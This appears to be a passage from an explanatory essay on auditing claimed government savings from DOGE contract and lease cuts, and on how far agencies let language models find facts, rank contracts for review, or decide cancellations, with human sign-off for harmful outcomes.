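Then someone has to find out whether the work moved elsewhere. The Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract to modernize a defense agency's financial management, and DOGE counted the cut as savings. The Air Force later extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the work. The new contract alone used up nearly all of the claimed savings.

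Ending an agreement also has costs, such as settlements with suppliers. The government gave notice on one lease and then changed its mind, but the owner refused to let it withdraw the notice. The new lease costs over $1.5 million more per year, with a five-year commitment.

Last, the agency should ask what would have happened anyway. Of the 264 leases, 108 were already set to end before DOGE existed. DOGE had claimed $14.7 million in savings from one health contract, but that contract reached its end date and the agency released $141,489 in leftover funds.

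Some of DOGE's errors understated its savings. For example, it reported no savings on a COVID-19 testing contract from which the health department had released about $50 million.

Passing all five checks doesn't show that the spending was wasteful. For example, cancelling the upkeep of the ceiling lifts would save money at first, but somebody could fall as a result.

### Finding, ranking or deciding

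An operator can have a model find facts and passages, rank items for people to review, or decide what happens to them.

Finding facts is the easiest of these tasks to supervise. A reviewer can check a quoted passage or a matched invoice in seconds, and the model does the reading that people have no time for. San Francisco used a language model this way to find its required reports. The main danger is what the model leaves out, because a reviewer who sees three correct quotations may not look for a fourth that changes the answer. Reviewers can estimate how often the model misses something by searching some complete files by hand.

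Ranking makes sense when there are far more items than reviewers, as in the Swedish screening trial. A badly ranked contract waits longer for review, which usually does less harm than wrongly cancelling it. But the order still depends on the criterion used. A list sorted by dollars puts large hospital contracts first, while one sorted by likely duplication might start with magazine subscriptions. If reviewers never get past the top 500, the model's ranking in effect keeps everything below that point, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

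Letting the model decide is fastest, and the case for it is stronger than critics sometimes admit. People are inconsistent too. One of Koomullil's readers changed a quarter of the labels when judging the same grants a second time. Human review may add little but delay when a written rule settles nearly every case, the model has done as well as experts in testing, and the agency can quickly undo a mistake. Renewing a routine software license that staff use every day is one example.

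Cancelling a hospital's equipment contract by mistake can do serious harm that is hard to undo, and somebody has to explain the choice to the supplier, the hospital and perhaps a judge. In the NEH case, the court held the government responsible for classifications it had adopted from ChatGPT. According to Hanson, GAO concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to private companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first.

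An agency can give software more authority over one outcome than the other. WISeR lets software approve a request alone but requires a clinician for a refusal. The VA could likewise let a model clear contracts that plainly meet the test for keeping them, and require a named official to read the file and sign each cancellation.
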